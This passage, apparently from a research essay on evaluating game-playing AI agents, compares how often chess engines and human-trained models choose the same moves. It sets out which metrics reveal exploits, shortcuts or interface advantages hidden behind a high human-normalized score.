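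Even among people, skill alone accounts for a good deal of difference in play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia models trained on players rated 1100 and 1300 chose the same move 79% of the time, while those trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 did so 65% of the time. The strongest version of Leela agreed with the 1900 model in 63% of positions, and the strongest version of Stockfish did so in 46%. Leela thus differs from good club players about as much as they differ from weak ones, and Stockfish differs from them much more. The two engines agreed with each other only 47% of the time, so strong chess can differ from human chess in more than one way.

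A low rate of matching human moves is easier to interpret alongside a measure of move quality. If an agent departs from human moves mostly where those moves were mistakes, it is differing as a stronger player would. AlphaGo's move 37 was one such departure. If the agent also departs where the human move was best, and does worse as a result, the difference suggests a weakness. The measure of quality has to be independent of the agent, because KataGo, for example, would greatly overrate its own moves around a ring of stones.

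### Which metric for which difference

No metric here detects everything that a high HNS can conceal. The table therefore also includes simplification tests and records of peak action rates.

| What may lie behind the score | Metrics likely to reveal it | Metrics likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A degenerate strategy or an exploit | Shares of points by source, state overlap, raters or judges with checks of the game state | Playstyle distance, if the unusual play happens where people never go |
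| A shortcut | Simplification tests, and shared mistakes on positions where the cue is misleading | Shares of points, state overlap, human raters |
| A physical or interface advantage | Peak action rates, reaction times, scores under human limits | Shares of points, move-matching |
| A new and legitimate strategy | Low move-matching together with high agreement with a solver | Human raters, who may take it for a mistake |

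Heatmaps can suggest which cue to test, but they don't measure how much an agent's play differs from people's. In cooperative games, researchers also need cross-play scores to detect private conventions.

For a typical video game, a short set of figures beside HNS would cover most of these cases:

- The share of points from each source, for the agent and for several people, with the human–human divergence.
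- The share of episodes in which the agent beats the human baseline.
- State overlap or playstyle similarity between the agent and people, next to the same figure between people.
- The agent's score on at least one easier version of the game, with human scores on that version.
- The agent's reaction time and its fastest bursts of actions, next to those of people.

In games with a solver or a strong independent engine, researchers can also measure move-matching by skill level and agreement with the solver. Collecting the agent's data for all these metrics takes little extra work, since the episodes that produce the HNS also produce the records. Collecting human data takes more, because a benchmark that now relies on one tester's average would need recordings from perhaps ten people, which gives 45 pairs for the human–human comparison. Researchers would have to collect these recordings only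 once per game.
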